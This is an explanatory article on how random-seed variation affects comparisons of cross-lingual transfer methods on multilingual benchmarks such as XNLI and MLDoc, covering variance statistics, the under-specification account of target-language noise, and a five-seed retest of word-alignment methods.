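# Comparing cross-lingual transfer methods fairly: random seeds, single runs and small gains on multilingual benchmarks

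## Transfer methods, multilingual benchmarks and what a random seed changes

Cross-lingual transfer means training a model on a task in one language, the source, and using it for the same task in others, the targets. The source is usually English, because most labelled data is in English. People have to label training examples by hand, and Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) wrote in *XNLI* that doing this in every language a large product serves is nearly impossible. Researchers have proposed many methods to improve transfer, and they compare them by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items in several languages. The best method often wins by only a point or two on a 100-point scale. Retraining the same method with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can change its score by as much.

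### From English training data to a Swahili test

Natural language inference is the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. In XNLI, the test set of Conneau and colleagues, the English premise "You don't have to stay there" entails the hypothesis "You can leave". One of the Swahili pairs is neutral: the premise describes a plastic gun, and the hypothesis claims that it lasts longer than a metal one.

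A typical experiment starts with a multilingual encoder, a network that turns text into vectors of numbers and is already trained on raw text in about a hundred languages. Most studies from 2020 to 2023 use mBERT, which was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, or XLM-R, which was trained on far more text from the web. The researcher adds a small layer with one output per label, then fine-tunes the network (continues its training) on 392,702 labelled English sentence pairs and no labelled Swahili ones. She then tests it on 5,010 Swahili pairs and measures the share it labels correctly.

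*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) evaluated cross-lingual transfer with mBERT and reported an average accuracy of 65.4 percent over XNLI's fifteen languages, where guessing would score about 33 percent. English scored 16.5 points above the average of the other fourteen.

Zero-shot transfer uses no labelled examples in the target language. Few-shot transfer uses a small number, between 5 and 250 per language in the experiments in *Free Lunch* (Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš, 2023). *Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines zero-shot more strictly, also ruling out parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The looser definition is more useful for comparing methods, since several of them depend on parallel text.

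Plain fine-tuning, as in the Swahili example, is the baseline for comparing other methods. Alignment methods use parallel text to pull the vectors of a word and its translation closer together. Wu and Dredze (2020) tested several in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* Adapters are small sets of extra weights, one set per language, added to a shared model. Translation methods either translate the English training data into the target language ("translate-train") or translate the test items into English ("translate-test"). In 2018, before mBERT, Conneau and colleagues got 61.8 percent in Swahili from translate-test and 55.7 percent from an aligned encoder. More recent work also fine-tunes large language models, which generate an answer as text, whereas an encoder with a task layer outputs a label.

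### Tasks, metrics and averages

Besides XNLI, a few datasets are used often. *A Corpus for Multilingual Document Classification in Eight Languages* (Schwenk and Li, 2018) presents MLDoc, where a model assigns each Reuters news story to one of four topics. Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Part-of-speech tagging gives each word its grammatical class, such as noun or verb, and dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on. In the question-answering datasets, the answer is a stretch of a given passage.

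| Task | Dataset | Languages | Test items per language | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | XNLI | 15 | 5,010 pairs | accuracy |
| Document classification | MLDoc | 8 | 4,000 stories | accuracy |
| Named entities | WikiANN | 40 | 1,000–10,000 sentences | F1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Universal Dependencies | 33 | 47–20,436 sentences | F1 or accuracy |
| Parsing | Universal Dependencies | 9 (Wu and Dredze) | varies by language | labelled attachment score |
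| Question answering | XQuAD | 11 | 1,190 questions | F1, exact match |
| Question answering | MLQA | 7 | 4,517–11,590 questions | F1, exact match |
| Question answering | TyDiQA-GoldP | 9 | 323–2,719 questions | F1, exact match |

Most of these figures describe the datasets as they appear in XTREME, Hu and colleagues' benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages, which does not include MLDoc or parsing.

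Accuracy is the share of items given the right label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the items the model marked that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should have marked that it found. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference. The labelled attachment score is the share of words for which the parser finds both the right head (the word it depends on) and the right grammatical relation.

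Scores reported under the same metric name are not comparable if the papers calculate them differently. For named entities, Wu and Dredze compute F1 over whole names, so a partly correct name gets no credit, while Schmidt and colleagues compute it over single tokens (words or pieces of words).

The test sets also differ in construction. The XNLI items are professional translations of one English set, so every language has the same questions. Two bilingual annotators who relabelled samples recovered the original label for 85 percent of the English pairs and 83 percent of the French, which suggests that translation changed few answers. MLDoc's stories are not translations of one another, but Schwenk and Li balanced the four topics because, in an earlier selection from the same news archive, corporate news made up 1.5 percent of the English test set and 21.4 percent of the French.

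A benchmark's average over languages is usually the unweighted mean of the per-language scores. Every language counts the same, whether its test set has 47 sentences or 20,436, and a 3-point gain in one of fifteen languages raises the average by 0.2. XTREME also averages over tasks. Its overall score for mBERT, 59.8, is the mean of nine task scores, and the score for each question-answering task is the mean of its F1 and exact match. A small difference between two such averages may come from almost any language or task.

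### What the seed fixes, in training and in generation

Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence.

In fine-tuning, the random seed determines the starting weights of the new task layer and the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used an English encoder with 340 million weights, of which only the 2,048 in the final layer started from random values. They used separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order and trained every combination, for a total of 625 runs on each of three small tasks. The two contributed about equally to the variation in scores. Dropout adds more randomness by setting randomly chosen internal values of the network to zero at each training step, a tenth of them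 in that study. In few-shot transfer, the choice of examples is another source of variation, so Schmidt and colleagues drew five different sets and trained with five seeds on each.

For large language models, a random seed changes much the same things. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists batch order and initial parameters, and adds that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning such models costs so much. Its experiments used three seeds.

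Changing the random seed does not change the pretrained weights, the training data, the learning rate or the test set. A run is one complete training of a model with one configuration and one seed.

In text generation, a seed can also affect the output at test time. An encoder with a task layer gives the same label whenever the weights and input are the same, rounding aside. A large language model instead writes its answer one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which the decoder uses to draw one token at random. The new token is added to the text and the cycle repeats, so one different draw early on can lead to a different answer. The seed fixes these draws. Greedy decoding involves no random draws because it always takes the top-scoring token.

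Even then the output can change. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding. On a computer, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit, and the order of the additions depends on factors such as the number of graphics processors and how many prompts they process together (the batch size). If two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, that digit can determine which one the model picks. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under twelve hardware and batch settings. For one reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across settings in a 16-bit number format and did not vary in a 32-bit one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller test with one prompt. In a batch of eight identical copies, the output diverged at token 58 from the output of the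 prompt run alone, but batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo output exactly. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test shows that reporting a seed does not guarantee the same output on another machine.

### A score is one draw

A method's score varies from one training run to the next, so a paper with a single run reports one draw from the distribution of scores the method could have produced.

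Suppose five runs of plain fine-tuning, alike except for the seed, reach these accuracies in Swahili (the numbers are invented): 49.0, 50.5, 48.2, 51.1 and 49.7. The mean is 49.7. The standard deviation measures how far single runs tend to fall from that mean:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The five runs deviate from their mean by −0.7, 0.8, −1.5, 1.4 and 0. The squared deviations add up to 5.34, so the standard deviation, which measures the seed noise, is √(5.34/4) = 1.16. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, here 1.16/√5 = 0.52, and it measures how far the mean of five runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many. With twenty runs, the standard deviation would stay near 1.2, but the standard error would fall to about 0.26.

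The same five runs can be reported as 49.7 ± 1.2 (standard deviation), 49.7 ± 0.5 (standard error) or 49.7 ± 1.4 (95 percent confidence interval). If the five runs were repeated many times and the confidence interval recalculated each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean. All three figures are correct, so readers can't tell which one an unlabelled "±" refers to.

Whether ± 0.5 is a standard error or a standard deviation matters when comparing two methods. Suppose one method scores 49.7 ± 0.5 and another scores 50.9 ± 0.5, each over five runs. If the 0.5 is a standard error, the gap of 1.2 points is 1.7 times its own standard error, which chance could easily produce. If it is a standard deviation, the gap is 3.8 times its standard error, and chance is a poor explanation.

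Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, says that many authors choose the standard error to make their data look less variable. The standard error is also easy to over-interpret. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, with three observations the range of one standard error either side of the mean is only a 58 percent confidence interval. Measures of spread can also be mislabeled. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, report a "variance" that is actually a standard deviation, because its formula ends in a square root. Wu and Dredze properly state that the measure they report is the standard deviation over five seeds.

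Runs with nearly the same score can still get different questions right. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an English encoder with five seeds on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy averaged 85.05 percent and varied by only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty on average.

### Three questions behind one comparison

"A beats B" can mean that one particular trained copy of A beats one particular trained copy of B. Someone choosing which of two finished models to deploy needs to know only that, and one run of each is enough. The remaining uncertainty is test-set sampling error, which comes from using a finite test set. For a model with 65 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 points on 5,010 items and 2.7 points on 323.

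Papers that propose a method usually mean that it beats another on average across possible training runs. Only several runs of each method can support that claim, however large the test set. Keung and colleagues point out that a gap of 2.5 points on MLDoc or XNLI passes the usual significance test for two proportions, although in many languages their own runs of a single method differed by more than that. The test compares only two sets of trained weights, so it can't show whether the gap would hold with other seeds, and a "state-of-the-art" result may be due to a lucky seed.

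Whether A would also win in untested languages is a separate question, because the tested languages are a sample, and not a random one. Hu and colleagues chose theirs partly by the size of their Wikipedias and by which datasets already covered them. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) divide the variance of a score into parts due to the language, the seed and the test set. They sampled five answers to each XQuAD question from each of four large language models. For gemma2-9B, the standard deviation between languages was 5.05 points. Within a language, it averaged 0.74 points between seeds and 0.95 between resampled test sets. These figures describe one model's scores, and the gap between two methods may vary less across languages, since a hard language tends to be hard for both. But more seeds don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of languages.

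## How far scores move between runs of the same method, and why

Four papers published results for the same mBERT baseline, fine-tuned on English MLDoc stories and tested zero-shot in other languages. All four used the same pretrained weights and data. Keung and colleagues compared the results and found that the English accuracies agreed to within 1 point, while the Japanese accuracies differed by up to 16.7 points. None of the four papers had the best score in every language.

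Keung and colleagues then measured how much of this the seed alone could produce. They fine-tuned mBERT on MLDoc ten times, changing only the seed. In each run they saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after every 2 percent of the training data and kept the one that scored best on English development data, which is labelled data set aside for such choices. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each language, with the difference in brackets. The English figure for the reruns comes from development data, and all the others come from test data.

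| Language | Four published baselines | Ten reruns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.2–94.2 (1.0) | 96.8–97.7 (0.9) |
| German | 78.9–82.4 (3.5) | 81.7–87.6 (5.9) |
| Spanish | 72.1–79.5 (7.4) | 77.7–82.3 (4.6) |
| French | 72.6–83.0 (10.4) | 63.4–78.4 (15.0) |
| Italian | 63.7–68.9 (5.2) | 63.2–69.2 (6.0) |
| Japanese | 56.5–73.2 (16.7) | 60.6–67.7 (7.1) |
| Russian | 70.7–73.7 (3.0) | 64.5–71.7 (7.2) |
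| Chinese | 66.2–76.9 (10.7) | 62.6–70.2 (7.6) |

A single training run of this model could have produced a French accuracy of 63 or 78 percent, depending on the seed. But the seed probably doesn't explain all of the differences between the published scores. In Japanese, the rerun scores span less than half the gap between the published ones. Two of the four published scores in Japanese, and three of the four in Chinese, are higher than any rerun. The papers probably also used different training settings.

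On XNLI, scores varied less across the ten reruns. The range was smallest in Turkish, at 1.6 points, and largest in Thai, at 4.3. Swahili accuracy ran from 47.8 to 50.9 percent, and English development accuracy again stayed within 0.9 points. A range tends to grow with the number of runs, and for ten draws from a normal distribution it averages about 3.1 standard deviations. Dividing by 3.1 gives a standard deviation across seeds of roughly 1.4 points in Thai and 1.0 in Swahili, compared with 4.9 in French on MLDoc.

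Part of this variation arises within a single run. As training continued, English accuracy on MLDoc levelled off, but Spanish and Japanese accuracy kept rising and falling by several points. The final scores in those languages therefore depend on which checkpoint is chosen, and English development data is a poor guide to how well a checkpoint will do in them.

Published F1 scores for mBERT on MLQA, a question-answering benchmark, also vary less in English than in Hindi or Arabic. Across three papers, they differ by 2.8 points in English, 6.4 in Hindi and 6.6 in Arabic.

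### Seed noise by language and task

The English scores in Keung and colleagues' reruns may look steadier than they are, because each was measured on the same data used to pick the best of many checkpoints. Test scores don't have this problem. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-Lingual Representation?* (Wu, 2022), a doctoral thesis, reports test scores over five seeds for English and eight target languages, with all training data in English. The table gives the standard deviations in points.

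| Task | English, mBERT | Steadiest target, mBERT | Noisiest target, mBERT | Mean of nine languages, mBERT | Mean of nine languages, XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 0.3 | 0.2 (German) | 1.2 (Spanish) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Named entities | 0.2 | 0.3 (German, French) | 2.9 (Arabic) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.1 | 0.2 (Spanish, Vietnamese) | 1.1 (Chinese) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
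| Parsing | 0.1 | 0.1 (Spanish) | 0.6 (Russian) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The means in the last two columns show how much the score for a typical single language varies between runs. A benchmark average over the nine languages would vary less, unless the scores for all the languages rose and fell together.

English scores vary little between runs on every task. Scores in some target languages are nearly as steady, but others vary much more. In named entity recognition, mBERT averaged 42.0 F1 in Arabic with a standard deviation of 2.9, and 73.3 in Spanish with a standard deviation of 2.5. Low scores don't always vary more, since Chinese averaged only 51.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so a difference between 0.2 and 0.3, for example, isn't meaningful here.

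In *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Chen and Ritter (2020) fine-tuned 240 mBERT models on English data, using twenty seeds for each of twelve combinations of learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data). Among the 60 models they kept for testing, F1 on Spanish named entities averaged 75 and ranged from around 70 to 78. Both the seeds and the settings contributed to this range, so varying the seed alone would probably produce a narrower one. A researcher who tries a few settings and seeds, and has no Spanish data for choosing between the resulting models, could get a score anywhere in the full range.

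Scores also vary between seeds when the source language is not English. Beukman and Fokam (2023), in *Analysing Cross-Lingual Transfer in Low-Resourced African Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned XLM-R on each of ten African languages in turn and tested every model on all ten, with five seeds. The standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.3 points of F1 when the training and test languages were the same, and generally larger when they differed. Models trained on Luo, which had 644 training sentences while every other language had at least 1,750, were the least stable. Transfer into Amharic, the only one of the ten not written in Latin script, also varied more than average.

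Scores can also vary widely when a model is trained and tested in the same language. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their English encoder on thirteen English tasks, and the standard deviation over five seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 points. The largest value came from RTE, a small inference task with two labels, where accuracy averaged 69.6 percent. For five scores with that average to have a standard deviation of 18.22, at least one must be below 59 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model probably learned almost nothing in one or more runs.

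### Larger and newer models

Fine-tuned language models show seed noise of a similar size. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) covers models of 2 to 8 billion weights and Nepali written in Latin letters. It uses chrF++, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely an output's sequences of characters and words match those of a reference text. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 points, and the paper concludes that a difference of about one point between single runs can't be interpreted. In one run of one model, training diverged (broke down). Larger models also have occasional bad runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one of three runs of a 35-billion-weight model fine-tuned for Greek finished nearly 8 points below the other two.

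*Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) used ten seeds to study how much training data in one language helps a speech model in another, measured as a ratio to the gain a language gets from its own data. For recognising a speaker's gender, the typical size of these ratios was 0.94 and the median standard error was 0.06. For speaker verification (deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker), the figures were 2.25 and 0.47. Both effects are several times their standard errors, but those are errors of an estimate from ten seeds. The spread of single runs is √10 times larger, or about 1.5 for speaker verification, so one run per language pair would have left many of those effects in doubt.

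### How often two equal methods differ by a point

Suppose two methods are equally good and a researcher trains each once, getting scores A and B. Let σ be the standard deviation of each method's score across seeds. The variances of independent scores add, so the difference A − B has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2·σ, about 1.4 times that of either score.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of a gap of at least d points in either direction is

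P(|A − B| ≥ d) = 2 · (1 − Φ(d / (√2σ)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For σ = 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.13. A gap of 1 point is then 0.88 standard deviations, and Φ(0.88) is about 0.81, which makes the probability 2 × 0.19, or 38 percent. The table repeats the calculation for four of the mBERT standard deviations in Wu's thesis.

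| Seed noise σ | Where it occurs | Gap of at least 1 point | Gap of at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | XNLI, English | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | XNLI, mean of nine languages | 38% | 8% |
| 1.3 | Named entities, mean of nine languages | 59% | 28% |
| 2.9 | Named entities, Arabic | 81% | 63% |

On a typical XNLI language, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by a point or more in about two comparisons in five. The new method will be ahead in half of those, or about one comparison in five. A one-point gain between single runs would be fairly good evidence of an improvement in English, but it is hardly any evidence for Arabic named entities.

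The formula assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't hold when a run occasionally collapses, as seems to have happened on RTE and in Greek. Very large gaps are then more common than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that both methods are equally noisy. If they aren't, the standard deviation of the difference is √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to comparisons of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model. For its main averages, it treats a difference as larger than run-to-run variation only when it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in the seed. The same rule would require a gap of 2.3 points when the standard deviation across seeds (σ) is 0.8, and 3.7 points when it is 1.3.

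Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe being misled by noise in *MGhana-ST*. They trained models to translate speech in four Ghanaian language varieties into English text, to test whether one model trained on all four does better than a separate model for each. This is joint training, not zero-shot transfer, but the comparison has the same form. They scored the models in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. At first they trained each model once, and joint training seemed to help three of the four varieties. They later repeated the comparison with three new seeds.

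| Variety | Gain from joint training, one run each | Gain, means of three runs | Standard deviation, separate model | Standard deviation, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ga | +2.95 | +0.51 | 1.63 | 0.35 |
| Twi | +1.68 | +0.06 | 2.20 | 0.07 |
| Fante | +0.46 | −5.11 | 0.79 | 1.43 |
| Ewe | −4.46 | −6.99 | 0.56 | 1.15 |

None of the gains remained, and the one in Fante became a large loss. Acquaye and colleagues argue that for Ga and Twi, the separate models' scores varied more between runs, so the apparent gain depended mostly on how lucky the separate run had been. The standard deviations fit this explanation in Twi, where chance would produce a gain of at least 1.68 about 22 percent of the time if the methods were equal. In Ga, chance would produce a gain of at least 2.95 only about 4 percent of the time.

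The individual scores suggest that the joint model was noisier than its standard deviations indicate. In Ga, the first separate run scored only 0.49 below the later mean, while the first joint run scored 1.95 above its later mean, more than five of its standard deviations. In Twi, the first joint run was more than ten standard deviations above its later mean. Either something other than the seed changed between the two rounds, or the joint model's standard deviations were far too low, which can easily happen with only three runs.

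### Why the target language varies more than the source

In most of these experiments, the source and target scores come from the same runs, so any explanation must account for why a change of seed that barely affects English scores can move Arabic scores by several points.

Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, argue that source-language data doesn't contain enough information to determine how well a model will perform in the target language. Many different sets of weights solve the task equally well in English, but only some of them also solve it in Arabic, and the English data provides no basis for choosing those.

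Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b. Its English predictions depend only on a + b and are perfect whenever the sum is 1, while its Arabic predictions depend only on a. Training on English stops somewhere on the line a + b = 1, and the seed determines where. Every run therefore gets the same English score, but the Arabic score depends on the run's value of a.

To look for something similar in real encoders, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models from the same initial weights. One saw only source-language data. The other, the bilingual model, saw labelled data in both the source and the target language, so it is a solution that training could have found with target-language labels. They then mixed the two sets of weights:

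θ(α) = α · θ_bilingual + (1 − α) · θ_source

θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α sets the proportions of the mixture. Setting α = 0 gives the source-only model and α = 1 gives the bilingual model. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in the two models. Wu and colleagues tested the mixed models without further training on development data in both languages, for values of α from −0.5 to 1.5.

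The experiments covered natural language inference, named entity recognition, part-of-speech tagging and parsing, using mBERT and the large version of XLM-R. The source languages were English and Arabic, and there were eight target languages. Each result is a mean over three seeds. To combine results across tasks and language pairs, every score was divided by the matching bilingual model's score.

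As α increased from 0 to 1, source-language performance stayed level, while target-language performance started low and rose smoothly and almost linearly. The only irregularity was a slight dip for mBERT near α = 0.1 and α = 0.9.

Source-language scores stay level across all mixtures of the source-only and bilingual models, so source-language data can't be used to choose between them. If the two models had been unrelated solutions, the mixtures would probably have done badly even in the source language. In the target language, a small change in the source-only model's weights changes the score. Wu and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity turns small differences between runs into large differences in target-language scores.

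They also mapped a plane by adding a third model, trained only on the target language:

θ(α₁, α₂) = θ_bilingual + α₁(θ_source − θ_bilingual) + α₂(θ_target − θ_bilingual)

On this map too, the source-only model is at a point where the surface is flat for the source language but slopes for the target language. The slope is gentler for XLM-R than for mBERT.

### Gaps in the evidence

The experiment shows that English data doesn't determine the target-language score, but it doesn't directly show that this causes seed noise. The models at the two ends of each path share their initial weights, because mixing models from separate runs can fail for an unrelated reason. Schmidt and colleagues point out that task layers with different random starting weights are nearly orthogonal and don't line up across runs. Each path therefore leads from a source-only model to a better solution, and the models that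 other seeds produce lie elsewhere. This explains seed noise only if those models differ in directions along which the target score changes. That is plausible, but three seeds are too few to show how the models are spread.

Comparing the two encoders gives even weaker evidence. If a gentler slope means less noise, XLM-R should vary less than mBERT, and Wu and colleagues expect bigger encoders to reduce the problem for this reason. In the five-seed results of Wu's thesis, XLM-R large had a higher average score than mBERT on all four tasks, but its scores varied less only on XNLI. On parsing, its mean standard deviation was twice mBERT's, and for named entities in Arabic its standard deviation reached 4.3 points. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so even a clear difference in noise couldn't be attributed to the slope.

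*Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Bassi, Ataman and Cho, 2024) later tested a related idea on mBERT and a small version of mT5, another multilingual model. It fine-tuned the models on English XNLI with several training methods and measured sharpness, which is how much a model's loss (its error on the task) rises after a small change to its weights. Greater sharpness went with lower accuracy, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.85. However, these correlations appear to compare languages within a model, and the mBERT results are averaged over eight seeds, which removes the variation between seeds that sharpness is supposed to explain. The study therefore supports a link between flatness (low sharpness) and accurate transfer, but doesn't test whether flatter models' scores vary less between seeds.

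### Rival explanations

Keung and colleagues had blamed catastrophic forgetting, arguing that mBERT gradually loses what it had learned about other languages because it is fine-tuned only on English. As evidence, they compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run. On MLDoc, English and Japanese accuracy moved in the same direction in only 42 percent of pairs, so a gain in English more often came with a loss in Japanese. The pattern also appeared in four XNLI languages, including Swahili and Turkish, even though the English and target-language items in XNLI are translations of each other.

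Wu and colleagues object that training methods designed to preserve a model's multilingual abilities raise target scores without closing the gap to models trained on target data. But their argument concerns average scores, which are little help in judging whether forgetting makes runs differ from one another. The two accounts are also compatible, since forgetting describes how target performance can drift during training and under-specification explains why English data doesn't stop it.

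Small training sets may also make scores vary more between runs, but the evidence is mixed. Luo had the fewest sentences and the noisiest transfer. But in Wu's thesis, the mean standard deviation was 0.5 points for part-of-speech tagging, which had 12,543 English training sentences, and 0.8 for XNLI, which had 392,703 pairs. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size. Across the English tasks of Zhou and colleagues, the correlation between training-set size and seed noise was only −0.25. Wu and colleagues also cite a finding that small and large training sets give similar variance when the number of weight updates is the same.

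Faulty optimisers can also cause instability. The original code for BERT, the English model on which mBERT is based, used a version of the Adam optimiser that left out a correction for the first training steps, and researchers traced much of the instability of English fine-tuning to this omission. However, Wu and colleagues note from earlier experiments that target scores vary widely even with the standard version of Adam.

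Small data, a faulty optimiser, the starting weights and the data order can all make runs end at different weights. But they affect the whole run, so on their own they don't explain why English scores stay steady while Arabic scores move. Under-specification explains why such differences would show up mainly in the target language, so it can work alongside these other causes.

If the account is right, labelled target data should reduce seed noise, because it rules out solutions that work only in the source language. Wu and colleagues suggest supplying it through few-shot transfer or automatically labelled target text. In the African-language experiments, scores were generally steadier when a model was trained on the test language, which fits this prediction. Forgetting would also explain this result, because a model that keeps training on a language is less likely to forget it.

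## Retesting reported gains with five seeds: the case of language alignment

Many published gains in transfer are no larger than the seed noise in a single run. Wu and Dredze retested the gains claimed for alignment methods, and most disappeared when they averaged over five seeds. But they also changed the parallel text, the languages and some details of the methods, so seed noise may not explain the whole loss.

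Alignment is meant to help because a task layer trained on English can work in other languages only if their sentences get vectors similar to those of English sentences. mBERT's training data doesn't mark which words are translations of each other, so its vectors for "cat" and the German "Katze" match only partly. Alignment methods bring these vectors closer together, usually before fine-tuning on the task.

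### The original claim

Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, first measured how well mBERT's vectors match across languages. They took a word in one sentence, searched a collection of translated sentences for the word with the most similar vector, and checked whether that word was the correct translation in the correct sentence. The match was correct for 24.1 percent of words before alignment and 50.3 percent after, averaged over five languages paired with English.

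They then fine-tuned both versions of mBERT on English inference data and tested them on XNLI. Alignment raised accuracy by 2.78 points on average over the five target languages. The gains were 4.7 points in Bulgarian, 4.4 in Greek, 2.7 in German, 1.1 in French and 1.0 in Spanish.

XNLI was the only transfer task in the paper. The paper reports no standard deviations for its scores, and Wu and Dredze say the scores came from a single seed. They also cite a podcast in which the method's developers said they had seen no improvement on parsing.

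The results with different amounts of parallel text give some idea of which gains to trust. With 0, 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 sentence pairs per language, Greek accuracy was 67.0, 67.5, 69.6 and 71.4 percent. A steady rise over four separately trained models is less likely to be luck than one high score. English accuracy for the same four models was 80.4, 79.2, 81.1 and 80.1 percent, which shows no trend but varies by up to 1.9 points, more than the gains in Spanish and French.

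### Three ways to align an encoder

Each method needs pairs of words that translate each other. A program called a word aligner extracts these pairs from parallel sentences, with some mistakes. Let sᵢ be the encoder's vector for the English word in the i-th pair and tᵢ its vector for the translation.

Linear mapping leaves the encoder unchanged. For each target language, it learns a matrix W that moves that language's vectors towards the English ones:

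W* = argmin over W of Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − W tᵢ‖²

Researchers usually restrict W to a rotation, which preserves the distances between words within the language. *Cross-lingual Alignment vs Joint Training* (2019) applied this method to mBERT and notes that it works on fixed vectors, not on an encoder that is being fine-tuned. According to Wu and Dredze, that study improved named entity recognition in Spanish, Dutch and German with 30,000 sentence pairs, and another study improved parsing with 10,000 pairs.

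L2 alignment, the method of Cao and colleagues, changes the encoder's weights θ to reduce the average squared distance between the n pairs of vectors:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − tᵢ‖²

An encoder that gave every word the same vector would have zero loss but be useless. Cao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving the English vectors away from their original positions. Wu and Dredze replaced it with a penalty on changes to the weights, ‖θ − θ_pretrained‖², which takes less computation.

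Contrastive alignment was Wu and Dredze's own proposal. It requires a word to be closer to its translation than to other words, however far away the translation is. For one English word, the loss is

−log( exp(sim(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) )

where sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, the sum runs over all the target-language words in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The full loss averages this over all words and both directions.

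For example, "ate" in "He ate an apple" might have a similarity of 0.8 to "comió" (ate) and 0.6 to "manzana" (apple) in "Se comió una manzana". With only these two candidates, the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88. If both similarities fell by 0.3, the fraction and the loss would stay the same. L2 alignment doesn't use "manzana" and would pull "ate" and "comió" together in either case. Wu and Dredze expected the relative version to be less affected by the word aligner's mistakes. Their "weak" variant compares a word only with words of the other language, as in the formula, and their "strong" variant also compares it with other words of its own language.

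### The design of the retest

The seed-noise figures from Wu's thesis in the previous section come from this experiment, so the four tasks and the English training data are the same. The eight target languages are Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. Wu and Dredze chose five seeds before they started and used them for every task and model. They picked checkpoints by English development scores.

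They aligned mBERT and the base version of XLM-R with each method, using two sources of parallel text. One combined collections used in earlier work, such as United Nations documents and film subtitles. The other was OPUS-100, a random sample from a large collection of mixed quality, which is closer to the data most languages have. Both sources had a million sentence pairs per language, except that OPUS-100 had half a million for Hindi.

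The table gives the average scores over nine languages with the first source of text.

| Model | Inference | Named entities | Part-of-speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, no alignment | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 67.7 ± 1.3 | 78.3 ± 0.5 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| + linear mapping | 70.0 ± 0.6 | 63.7 ± 1.5 | 79.5 ± 0.5 | 53.6 ± 0.3 |
| + L2 | 69.7 ± 0.4 | 67.1 ± 1.0 | 78.0 ± 1.3 | 52.2 ± 0.7 |
| + weak contrastive | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 0.7 | 53.1 ± 0.6 |
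| + strong contrastive | 70.4 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 0.6 |
| XLM-R base, no alignment | 76.4 ± 0.5 | 66.4 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 0.6 | 57.3 ± 0.6 |
| + linear mapping | 73.4 ± 0.6 | 54.1 ± 0.9 | 81.3 ± 0.5 | 55.6 ± 0.5 |
| + L2 | 75.7 ± 0.5 | 65.7 ± 1.2 | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 56.2 ± 0.7 |
| + weak contrastive | 76.1 ± 0.7 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 81.5 ± 0.5 | 57.4 ± 0.4 |
| + strong contrastive | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 66.1 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.6 | 57.4 ± 0.5 |
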